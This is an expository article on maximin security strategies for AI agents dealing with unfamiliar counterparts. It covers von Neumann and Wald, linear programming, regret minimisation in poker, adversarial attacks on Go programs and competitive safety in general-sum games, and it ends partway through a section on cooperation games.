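# Maximin security strategies for AI agents facing unknown counterparts

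## Security strategies and the choice an agent faces

A security strategy maximises the payoff an agent can guarantee itself, whatever the other agents do. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on more than one party's choices. Game theorists also call it a maximin strategy, because it maximises the minimum payoff. It is relevant to artificial intelligence when a program acting for one person has to deal with another agent it knows nothing about. The program can protect itself against anything the other agent might do, or predict what the other agent will do and act on that prediction. These two approaches often lead to different actions.

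Buying and selling is a convenient case. AI agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), and researchers have begun to study such trade in controlled settings. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), two language-model agents haggled over the prices of real consumer products. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source environment for studying markets in which people delegate both the search and the purchase to agents.

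Suppose a purchasing agent wants one widget. The widget is worth 90 to its employer and costs the seller 40 to make, and each side knows only its own figure. (The numbers come from a negotiation test in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026).) Any price between 40 and 90 leaves both sides better off, so there is a gain of 50 to divide. The purchasing agent also doesn't know who built the selling agent, which may be a script that never moves from its opening price, a language model inclined to split the difference, or a system trained to find the most a buyer will pay. If the purchasing agent insists on a price of 45 and the seller gives way, the employer gains 45. If the seller is a script that asks 80 and never moves, insisting on 45 loses a purchase that would have gained the employer 10.

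Some evidence suggests that it matters which model the counterpart runs on. In December 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had Claude agents trade belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees, with no human intervention once trading began. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports an average price of $24.18 when the seller's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, and the buyer's ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When both agents ran on Opus, the average was $18.63. Part of that gap may reflect differences in which goods were sold, so it is better to compare sales of the same item. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice in four parallel runs of the market, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

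### The basic terms

A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the result. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. At the opposite extreme, all players receive the same payoff and need only coordinate. Most dealings fall between these extremes, with interests that may partly agree and partly conflict, and the term general-sum game covers them. The widget trade is an example because both sides prefer a sale at 65 to no sale but disagree about whether the price should be 65 or 55.

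A player can choose one action (a pure strategy) or randomise among several with fixed probabilities (a mixed strategy). When any player randomises, the relevant quantity is the expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

A best response is the strategy with the highest payoff given how the other players act. An agent that knew how its counterpart would act could simply choose its best response. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the rest. But an agent that plays its own part of an equilibrium has no assurance that an unfamiliar counterpart will play the other part.

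The security value is the highest expected payoff an agent can guarantee against every possible behaviour of the others, and a security strategy is any strategy that guarantees it. Write *u*(*s*, *t*) for the agent's expected payoff when it plays *s* and the others play *t*. Then:

security value = max over own strategies *s* of [ min over the others' strategies *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*) ]

For each of its own strategies, the agent finds the lowest payoff that the others' behaviour could leave it with. It then picks the strategy for which that payoff is highest. In the textbook *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) picture this as a sequence in which the agent first commits to a strategy. The others see the strategy, including its probabilities but not the action that the random draw will produce, and then choose whatever does the agent most damage.

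Real counterparts seldom have that aim, but the guarantee holds regardless. A security strategy is attractive because the agent need not assume that the others are rational or that they draw their actions from some known distribution. The agent does not even need to know their payoffs, since the formula uses only its own. Because the agent assumes so little, the guaranteed payoff can be low. In the widget trade, the buyer can secure only its reservation value, the payoff of walking away, because it cannot force a seller to sell.

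Outside zero-sum games, a security strategy can be quite different from an equilibrium strategy. A standard example is a couple choosing between two films. Each gets 2 from seeing their own favourite together, 1 from seeing the other's favourite together, and 0 if they go to different films. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give an equilibrium in which both randomise and the wife picks her favourite with probability 2/3. Her expected payoff there is 2/3, but if the husband always goes to his own favourite, the same strategy gives her only 1/3. To guarantee an expected payoff of 2/3 whichever film he chooses, she has to pick her favourite with probability 1/3 instead.

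### A two-by-two example

The following zero-sum game is small enough to solve by hand. The agent chooses a row and the opponent chooses a column at the same time. Each entry is the agent's payoff, and the opponent's payoff is its negative.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

If the agent has to settle on one row, it can guarantee only −1, since each row contains a −1. Some textbooks consider only this case. LaValle (2020), in *Deterministic Strategies*, defines a security strategy only for single actions. He uses costs rather than payoffs, so the player picks the action whose largest possible cost is smallest. Under that rule, the two rows here tie.

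Randomising does better. Let the agent play row 1 with probability *p* and row 2 otherwise. Against column 1 its expected payoff is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, which rises with *p*. Against column 2 it is −*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 − 2*p*, which falls. The agent can count on only the smaller of the two amounts, and the smaller amount is largest where the two are equal. Setting 3*p* − 1 = 1 − 2*p* gives *p* = 0.4 and a payoff of 0.2. So the security strategy is to play row 1 four times in ten, and the security value is 0.2. (Larger games need linear programming, a method for optimising under linear constraints, but the principle is the same.)

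Suppose the agent believes that its opponent always plays column 1. The best response is row 1, which earns 2, ten times the guaranteed amount. If the opponent switches to column 2, row 1 earns −1. The security strategy earns 0.2 in both cases, so it protects the agent from the switch but doesn't let it exploit the opponent's bad habit, however obvious the habit becomes.

The 0.2 is an average, and a single play can still go badly. Against an opponent who always plays column 1, the security strategy earns 2 with probability 0.4 and loses 1 with probability 0.6. Someone who deploys an agent for one large transaction may care more about that possible loss than about the average. The formula accounts for this only if the payoffs do, for instance if a ruinous loss is given a number low enough to reflect how bad it would be.

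### Von Neumann and Wald

John von Neumann supplied the theory behind this example, which he presented at a seminar in Göttingen in December 1926 and published in 1928. Kjeldsen (2001) recounts in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* that he began with the broad question of how one of *n* players should play to get the best result. This was difficult to answer because each player's result depends on choices the player does not control. Von Neumann simplified the problem by treating a strategy as a plan for every situation that could arise, so that each player makes just one choice, without knowing the others' choices. Even then, he could solve only the two-player zero-sum game.

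He argued there that one player can secure at least the largest of the row minimums, the "max min", no matter what the opponent does. The opponent can hold that player to at most the smallest of the column maximums, the "min max". If the two amounts are equal, neither side can hope for more against a competent adversary, and the game has a definite value. With pure strategies they may well differ. In the two-by-two game, the agent can secure −1 and the opponent can hold it only to 1, by playing column 2, which leaves the value between them unsettled. Von Neumann introduced mixed strategies to close this gap, and his minimax theorem establishes that they always do so in a finite two-player zero-sum game. In the example, the gap closes at 0.2, which both rows earn when the opponent plays column 1 with probability 0.4.

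Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that in these games a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each one is a security strategy. The prudent choice is therefore also the equilibrium choice, which is not true for the couple and their films. Kjeldsen records the complaint that the solution is too defensive even for zero-sum games, because it identifies only the best a player can do in the worst case.

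The statistician Abraham Wald extended worst-case reasoning from games to decisions that involve no adversary. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considered an experimenter who must choose a rule for acting on data without knowing which probability distribution produced them. Each rule carries a risk, the expected loss from wrong decisions plus the expected cost of the experiment, and the risk varies with the unknown distribution. If the experimenter has prior probabilities for the distributions, the natural choice is to minimise the average risk. Wald thought that such probabilities often do not exist or are unknown, and that minimising the maximum risk then seems generally reasonable. He also formulated the problem as a zero-sum game in which Nature picks the distribution and the experimenter picks the rule.

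Wald found a close connection between the two approaches. Under fairly general conditions, a rule that minimises the maximum risk also minimises the average risk under the least favourable prior probabilities. The same holds in the two-by-two game. An agent that predicts column 1 with probability 0.4 expects 0.2 from either row, so the security strategy is among its best responses to that prediction. In a sense, then, the cautious agent acts as if it had made a pessimistic prediction. Whether that pessimism is reasonable depends on the counterpart. An unfamiliar selling agent differs both from von Neumann's opponent, which wants the agent to lose, and from Wald's Nature, which has no aims. The selling agent has its own aims, which may or may not conflict with the buyer's.

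### Three senses of "safe"

People who call a strategy safe may mean that it guarantees a payoff, that an opponent can do little to exploit it, or that it does no harm to others. A strategy can have one of these properties without the others.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown use "safety level" to mean the payoff that the maximin strategy guarantees, which is 0.2 in the example. This payoff need not be attractive, or even positive.

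In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability measures how far below the security value the worst opponent can push a strategy's expected payoff. The agent's security strategy has an exploitability of zero. Always playing row 1 has an exploitability of 1.2, the distance from 0.2 down to −1. Playing the two rows with equal probability earns 0.5 against column 1 and 0 against column 2, so its exploitability is 0.2. Within one game, exploitability and guaranteed payoff rank strategies identically, which is probably why people confuse them. The opponent's security strategy in the example also has zero exploitability, but its guaranteed payoff is −0.2, so the opponent can play optimally and still lose on average. Low exploitability therefore doesn't establish whether an agent's owner should have entered the game.

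Neither measure accounts for harm to others, because the formula includes only the agent's own payoffs. In a zero-sum game, any positive guarantee for one side is a loss for the other. *Project Deal* provides a more ordinary example, though its agents followed prompts based on interviews with their owners rather than a maximin rule. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, did not seem to notice such differences. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the fair midpoint, participants gave an average of 4.05 to deals made by Opus and 4.06 to deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run of the market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run. Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot with self-selected participants, so the exact figures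 deserve little weight. But an agent that reliably protects its own side can leave the other side worse off, and the people on that side may not notice.

### Guarantee, predict, or predict within a loss limit

An agent that meets an unfamiliar counterpart has three broad policies. One is to play a security strategy and accept the security value as a guaranteed floor, without forming any view of the counterpart. In the two-by-two game, that means playing row 1 with probability 0.4 and expecting a payoff of 0.2.

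Another option is to build a counterpart model, a learned or assumed prediction of how the other agent will act, and play a best response to it. An agent that expects column 1 plays row 1 every time. It receives 2 if the model is right and −1 if the other agent plays column 2.

The remaining policy is to predict within a loss limit. *A maximin based, linear programming approach to worst-case scenario control* (2024) proposes such a rule for games. The player accepts a worst case somewhat below the maximin value so that it can act on beliefs about the opponent's behaviour. Game theorists call a strategy epsilon-safe if its worst-case expected payoff is at most a chosen amount, epsilon, below the security value. With epsilon set at 0.2, an agent that expects column 1 can raise the probability of row 1 from 0.4 to 0.5. Its expected payoff is then 0.5 if the opponent plays column 1 and 0 if the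 opponent plays column 2.

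## How a security strategy is computed and what it guarantees

Setting two payoffs equal solved the two-by-two game, but this method fails when each side has many actions, because the agent doesn't know in advance which of its own actions a security strategy will use. A linear programme finds both those actions and their probabilities.

### The linear programme

Take the two-by-two game again. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities of row 1 and row 2, and let *v* be the payoff that the agent tries to guarantee. The programme is to maximise *v* subject to:

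2*p*₁ − *p*₂ ≥ *v*

−*p*₁ + *p*₂ ≥ *v*

*p*₁ + *p*₂ = 1

*p*₁ ≥ 0 and *p*₂ ≥ 0

The left side of the first line is the agent's expected payoff when the opponent plays column 1, so the line requires that payoff to be at least *v*. The second line requires the same against column 2. The last two lines ensure that *p*₁ and *p*₂ form a valid probability distribution. The largest *v* that satisfies these constraints is 0.2, reached at *p*₁ = 0.4, as before.

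One inequality per column covers everything the opponent could do, including randomising. Against a mixture of columns, the agent earns a weighted average of its payoffs against the separate columns, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it. A game with 50 rows and 80 columns needs 51 variables and 80 such inequalities, which is a small problem for a computer.

The opponent can write a matching programme. It chooses column probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂ to minimise *w*, the most that the agent can earn from either row. The solution is *q*₁ = 0.4 and *w* = 0.2. Specialists call these two programmes duals of each other, and a basic theorem of linear programming establishes that their optimal values are equal. That equality is von Neumann's minimax theorem:

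max over *s* of [ min over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*) ] = min over *t* of [ max over *s* of *u*(*s*, *t*) ]

The agent commits first on the left side, as in the definition of the security value, and the opponent commits first on the right. Since the two sides are equal, the agent loses nothing by committing first. Its owner could even publish the code, as long as the individual random draws stayed secret.

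### Why equilibrium and security coincide

Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that equilibrium strategies and security strategies coincide in two-player zero-sum games. Let *s*\* and *t*\* be the agent's and the opponent's strategies in an equilibrium of such a game. By definition, the opponent cannot gain by abandoning *t*\*. Since the opponent's gain is the agent's loss, an agent that plays *s*\* is guaranteed a payoff of at least *u*(*s*\*, *t*\*). The agent cannot gain by abandoning *s*\* either, so every other strategy gives it at most *u*(*s*\*, *t*\*) when the opponent plays *t*\*. Therefore, no strategy guarantees the agent more than *s*\* does.

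The argument uses the opponent's incentives only to find the agent's lowest possible payoff, so the floor holds against an irrational opponent too. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same pair of inequalities to show that training a game-playing agent to maximize its worst-case payoff amounts to searching for an equilibrium. The first step depends on the game being zero-sum, which is why the wife's equilibrium strategy in the film example did not guarantee her equilibrium payoff.

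### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Poker is zero-sum, but it is too large to write out as a matrix. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet, has just under 10¹⁸ game states. A strategy must prescribe an action for every information set, which is a group of game states that the player cannot tell apart, such as those in which the player holds the same pair of nines and has seen the same bets. A matrix would need a row for every possible combination of these actions. A more compact linear programme grows only in proportion to the number of game states, but for this game it is still too large.

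Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced a method that approaches the solution by repeated play. Regret here means how much more the player would have earned by choosing some other action. The method, counterfactual regret minimisation or CFR, runs as follows:

1. Both players start with equal probabilities for all actions at every information set.
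2. At each information set, the program takes the expected payoff of each action and subtracts the expected payoff of the player's current strategy there. It multiplies the difference by the probability that chance and the opponent would let play reach that point if the player were trying to get there. (This "if" is what makes the regret counterfactual.)
3. The program adds the result to a running total for that action.
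4. In the next round, the player chooses among actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. If no total is positive, all actions again get equal probabilities.
5. After many rounds, the program outputs each player's average strategy over all of them.

The two-by-two game shows the updating without the tree, because each player makes only one decision. In the first round, both sides play half and half. Row 1 would have earned 0.5 and row 2 would have earned 0, against the agent's actual 0.25, so the totals of these differences are 0.25 and −0.25 and the agent moves entirely to row 1. The opponent, by the same rule, moves entirely to column 2. Now the agent earns −1 where row 2 would have earned 1. The total for row 2 rises to 1.75, and in the third round the agent plays row 1 with a probability of only 0.125. The strategies keep swinging, while the average probability of row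 1 settles towards 0.4. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) notes that in most variants of CFR only the average strategy converges to an equilibrium, so an agent that deployed the latest round's strategy would have no guarantee.

When both players have low regret, the agent's average strategy is close to a security strategy. Suppose that after many rounds neither player's average regret exceeds ε, and that the agent's average payoff is *m* per round. Because the opponent's regret is at most ε, no fixed opponent strategy would have held the agent's average strategy below *m* − ε. Because the agent's regret is also at most ε, no fixed strategy would have earned it more than *m* + ε against the opponent's average strategy, so the security value is at most *m* + ε. The agent's average strategy therefore guarantees a payoff within 2ε of the security value.

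Zinkevich and colleagues also prove that regret at each information set shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. In practice, CFR converges much faster, according to *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018).

Exploitability measures how much error remains, and computing it requires finding the opponent's best response. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, explain that this conventionally requires a pass through the whole game tree. For hold'em, that was infeasible when CFR appeared. Zinkevich and colleagues instead grouped similar hands, which reduced the game to about 1.65 × 10¹² states, and ran two billion rounds in under 14 days on four processors. Within the reduced game, an opponent playing the best response could win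 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, while a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths.

### Libratus and its successors

The best-known test of this approach came in January 2017, when the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four leading professionals over 20 days. No-limit hold'em allows bets of almost any size and has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Brown and Sandholm describe the program's three components in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. The first used a form of CFR to solve a simplified game in advance, producing a "blueprint" for the whole game. The second computed a finer strategy during play for the part of the game that each hand had reached. The third ran overnight and added bet sizes that the professionals had favoured and the blueprint had left out.

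The second component refined the program's strategy for the rest of a hand, which requires knowing which cards the opponent is likely to hold. Earlier programs had assumed that the opponent was following the blueprint, so an opponent could exploit them by playing differently. Libratus instead solved a modified game in which the opponent, with any hand, could decline to play on and take the payoff that the blueprint predicted for that hand. A solution to this game cannot leave the opponent much better off than before the refinement, whatever the opponent holds. In one small poker variant, refinement without this protection raised exploitability from 41 to 397 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is a forced opening bet), while refinement with it lowered exploitability to 10. In another variant the protection made the result worse, with exploitability of 22.6 compared with 5.5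 without it.

Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, a margin that would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 if the hands were independent. Brown and Sandholm write that, to a first approximation, it made no attempt to exploit its opponents. A security strategy can still gain when opponents make mistakes. In the two-by-two game, where neither column is a mistake, it earns 0.2 against every opponent. If a third column paid the agent 3 in both rows, the same strategy would earn 3 whenever the opponent chose it. Poker players have many chances to make such mistakes, and even professionals make some of them.

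Programs took longer to master Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced *DeepNash*, which was designed to approximate an equilibrium and reached the level of human experts. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, described a stronger program, Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train. It learned by playing against itself, with smaller and smaller updates to damp swings like those described above. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for a weakness, so the match was also a partial test of its worst-case performance.

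An even simpler training method succeeded at Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only the territory near their own. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors, always against its current self and with rewards only for winning or losing. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These results don't establish how exploitable the agent is, because exploitability is measured against the opponent that would do best against it, which may be neither of these players.

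### Three or more players

The argument for equilibrium strategies applies when only one opponent changes strategy, but two opponents can change together. Suppose that an agent and two opponents each secretly choose heads or tails. The agent receives 0 if all three choices match and 1 otherwise, and the opponents share whatever the agent fails to win. If everyone tosses a fair coin, all three match a quarter of the time and the agent's expected payoff is 0.75. This is a Nash equilibrium, because no player can change those odds alone. But if both opponents switch to heads every time while the agent keeps tossing its coin, all three match half the time and the agent's expected payoff drops to 0.5.

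An agent that spotted the switch could choose tails and win every round. The opponents can prevent this by sharing a random signal that the agent can't see, such as a coin toss that they both copy. Heads and tails then earn the agent 0.5 each, and knowing the opponents' method doesn't help. If the opponents have to randomise separately, an agent that knows their probabilities can earn at least 0.75. Without that knowledge, the agent can guarantee only 0.5 in either case, since two uncoordinated opponents might still happen to make the same choice. The agent can compute this guaranteed payoff by treating all the others as one opponent and solving the two-player programme. In a six-player game, that means preparing for five players to work together against it, which may be far too pessimistic.

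Equilibria also become harder to use. In Facebook AI's example, players choose places on a ring, and they are in equilibrium when they are equally far apart. There are infinitely many such arrangements, so players who each compute one separately will probably not end up evenly spaced. No one knows an efficient general method for finding an equilibrium with three or more players, as Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in their paper on Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em.

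Pluribus was built without this guarantee. Its designers wanted it to beat strong human players in practice, and they used algorithms that aren't guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium in six-player poker. According to Carnegie Mellon University, which developed the program with Facebook, Pluribus came out ahead over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In a separate test, professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost. A program can apparently play well against several opponents without a proof of security, but these results don't establish a limit on how much five players working together could win from it.

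### When the model of the game is wrong

A security strategy guarantees its payoff only in the game the designer modeled. Brown and Sandholm measured the effect of an omission by solving a small poker game without one of its three bet sizes, then letting the opponent use all three. When the program treated the missing bet as the nearest size in its model, its exploitability was 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand. When it solved the rest of the hand again with the actual bet included, exploitability fell to 119. Zinkevich and colleagues point out that the low figure they reported for their reduced game has the same limitation, because an opponent in real hold'em can distinguish hands that the reduced game groups together.

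The agent's own options can also turn out to be fewer than the model assumed. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) let an adversary remove legal actions from agents that had learned by self-play, mostly in small poker games. In the simplest version of one such game, with 50 states, well-chosen removals had 2.2 times the effect of random ones. In a version with 5,531 states they had 4.8 times the effect, and further training did not restore the agents' performance. Commerce is much harder to describe completely than poker. If a purchasing agent's model doesn't include charges added after the price is settled, the agent may have a perfect strategy for haggling over price and still lose money to a seller who then adds a delivery charge.

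### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

An approximate solution can be far from secure even when the rules are exact. Go's rules are clear, but the game has about 10¹⁷² possible states, too many for anyone to compute a program's exploitability exactly. Researchers can instead train an attacker against a fixed program. If the attacker wins, the program's worst case is at least as bad as that loss.

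In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play. The attackers could query a copy of KataGo's neural network but could not see its weights, and they made only legal moves. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early. After the researchers blocked that trick, a second attacker learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then captured. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to surpass the best humans. At ten million positions per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

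The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Years of victories over strong players had not revealed it, which is a reason for caution about the winning records in Stratego and Generals.io.

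KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The original attacker soon won almost no games, but after further training it won 47%. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two others. One alternated nine rounds of attack and retraining. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design was at fault. The table gives the results of newly trained attackers when the defending program examined 65,536 positions per move.

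| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on example positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

After the nine rounds, the program lost only a few per cent of games to attacks it had trained against. But one entirely new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computation, won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move and 4% when it examined 4,096. Nearly all the reliable attacks were variations on the same ring, which human players find easy to handle. The program seems to have learned to recognise particular examples but not the pattern they shared.

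Guo and colleagues give a more general reason why this kind of repair works less well than hoped. Retraining against a known attack produces another fixed strategy, which the next attacker can study, and even in simple zero-sum games this cycle of attack and retraining may not converge. They propose training directly towards the equilibrium and prove that their method reaches it in the limit. Actual training always stops short of that limit, and the proof doesn't bound how much the network can then lose.

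## What a security strategy costs when interests partly agree

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that expects competent play gives up nothing by being cautious, but in a general-sum game it may still give up nothing, or it may lose half of what it could have earned.

### A game in which caution is free

The best case for security play is a game that Aumann (1985) used as an example in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first and the counterpart's second.

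| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Row 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

If the agent plays row 1 with probability *p*, it expects 6 − 4*p* against column 1 and 4*p* against column 2. These are equal at *p* = 3/4, where the agent expects 3 whatever the counterpart does. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each of their actions half the time, and the agent again expects 3. But the equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee 3, because the agent expects 4 if the counterpart always plays column 1 and 2 if it always plays column 2. The agent's equilibrium probabilities have to keep the counterpart indifferent between its columns, so they depend on the counterpart's payoffs rather than on what would protect the agent.

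Tennenholtz (2002), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, proved that this happens in a whole class of games with two players and two actions each. His theorem has three conditions:

- No action is dominated, meaning that neither of a player's actions is always at least as good as the other and sometimes better.
- A player's two actions never tie against the same action of the other player.
- The player's security strategy mixes both actions.

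The security value then equals the player's expected payoff in a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is short. Let the agent's payoffs be *a* and *b* in row 1, and *c* and *d* in row 2. In the mixed equilibrium, the counterpart plays column 1 with the probability *q* that makes the agent's two rows equally good:

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* = *qc* + (1 − *q*)*d*

The agent's security strategy plays row 1 with the probability *p* that makes the two columns equally good for the agent:

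*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* = *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Solving for *q* and *p* and substituting them back gives the same payoff in both cases:

(*ad* − *bc*) / (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*)

For Aumann's game this is −24 / −8, or 3. The conditions ensure that all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

This result may show that the equilibrium is poor rather than that the security strategy is good. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, prove that a player's equilibrium payoff equals the security value only when the other side's equilibrium strategy holds that payoff as low as possible. In Aumann's game, a counterpart with no wish to harm the agent does as much damage as an enemy would. Tennenholtz's theorem also concerns only one equilibrium, and a game may have better ones. The game in which a couple chooses between two films meets his conditions,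 but the wife gets 2 or 1 in the equilibria where they go to the same film, both above her guaranteed 2/3.

Tennenholtz gives a counterexample for security strategies that use a single action:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 100, 100 | 40, 210 |
| Row 2 | 60, 200 | 50, 90 |

Row 2 guarantees the agent 50, and no mixture guarantees more. The only equilibrium gives the agent 52, which is 2 more than the guarantee, but an agent that plays row 2 may not actually earn less. In equilibrium the counterpart plays column 1 one time in five, and against that mixture row 2 also earns 52. If the counterpart knew that the agent always played row 2, it would choose column 1, which gives it 200 instead of 90, and the agent would receive 60. The counterpart's best response therefore helps the agent in this game, whereas in a zero-sum game it is always the response that hurts the agent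 most.

### Should rational players play it safe?

The game theorist John Harsanyi called a game "unprofitable" if its equilibrium gives each player no more than maximin play guarantees. Hargreaves Heap and Seven work through one of his examples, in which a player can guarantee 1.5, the same as the equilibrium payoff. That player's equilibrium strategy earns only 0.4 if the counterpart chooses whichever of its two actions is worse for the player.

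The advice to play the security strategy is unstable. If both players in Aumann's game follow it, the counterpart plays column 1 a quarter of the time. An agent that expects this can earn 3.5 by always playing row 1, instead of the guaranteed 3. The counterpart can reason the same way and switch to column 1, which earns it 4.5 against the agent's security strategy. If both switch, the outcome is row 1 and column 1, and the agent gets only 2. Defenders of equilibrium conclude that a theory of rational play cannot recommend maximin here, because players who believed the recommendation would have a reason to ignore it.

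Harsanyi's answer was that rational players should use maximin strategies in unprofitable games. According to Hargreaves Heap and Seven, Aumann and Michael Maschler tended to agree in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972), although the paper's stated subject is doubts about minimax play in zero-sum games with several moves. In 1985 Aumann wrote more bluntly of an unprofitable game that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". Harsanyi's answer seems better for an agent that meets an unfamiliar counterpart, because only an agent that can already predict its counterpart can get the extra half point, and the equilibrium strategy is riskier without offering a higher payoff.

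People don't reliably play either maximin or equilibrium strategies. In *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games* (Morgan and Sefton, 2002), neither strategy accounted for more than 53% of choices in either of the two games tested. In *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, players set their own probabilities, and their choices were again far from both strategies. Quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players usually pick the better action but make mistakes, predicted the average choices well. So an agent has little reason to assume that a human counterpart will play its part of the equilibrium, but a good model of human error might earn the agent more than its maximin guarantee.

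### Guaranteeing a share of the equilibrium payoff

A security strategy that guarantees less than an equilibrium payoff may still be acceptable if the shortfall is small. Tennenholtz calls a strategy C-competitive if, as the number of players grows, the lowest equilibrium payoff is at most C times the strategy's guaranteed payoff. When C is close to 1, the agent gives up little of that equilibrium payoff by not relying on other players to be rational.

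Tennenholtz's main example is load balancing. Suppose 300 users each send a message over one of two lines, and the users of each line share its value equally. The fast line is worth 600 and the slow line 300. In equilibrium, 200 users choose the fast line and 100 the slow one, and each gets 3. An agent that always takes the fast line can guarantee only 2, because everyone else might take it too. Tennenholtz's strategy takes the fast line with probability 1/3 and the slow line with probability 2/3. The agent then expects about 2.66 in the worst case, which is when the others split evenly between the lines.

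As the number of users grows, this guarantee approaches 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff, so the strategy is 9/8-competitive. The same bound holds whenever the slow line is worth more than half as much as the fast one. For two lines of any speeds, Tennenholtz finds a 4/3-competitive strategy.

The guarantee is weaker in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose that each of *n* buyers has a private valuation drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, a buyer with valuation *v* bids (1 − 1/*n*)*v* and has an expected payoff of *v*ⁿ/*n*. In the worst case that Tennenholtz considers, every rival bids its full valuation. The same bid then wins less often, and the buyer's expected payoff falls to (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹ times the equilibrium payoff. That factor is one half with two buyers and falls towards 1/*e*, or about 37%, as the number of buyers grows, which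 makes the strategy *e*-competitive. This guarantee is narrower than a true security value, since it assumes that the buyer knows how valuations are distributed and that no rival bids more than its own valuation.

In some markets, an agent can't guarantee itself a useful payoff. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008) reports on auctions in which advertisers bid for positions on a web page. When bidders know one another's valuations, the ratio between the equilibrium payoff and the best guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the number of bidders. When they know only their own valuations and the distribution of the others', the ratio can be as low as about 2 or *e*, depending on how clicks fall off from one position to the next. Where the guarantee is too far below the equilibrium payoff, Tennenholtz suggests that the agent predict the others' behaviour and play a best response.

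### Stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma and Chicken

In some very simple games, players who play safe give up a large part of the payoff they could have had. Eilon (1973) noted in *Further thoughts on the minimax principle* that players of general-sum games may find strategies with higher payoffs than maximin, but need restraint and cooperation to benefit from them. Three classic games differ in who loses when that cooperation is missing. The table gives the agent's payoffs, using the numbers in Hargreaves Heap and Seven, and the counterpart's payoffs mirror them.

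| Game | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the counterpart cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Chicken | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

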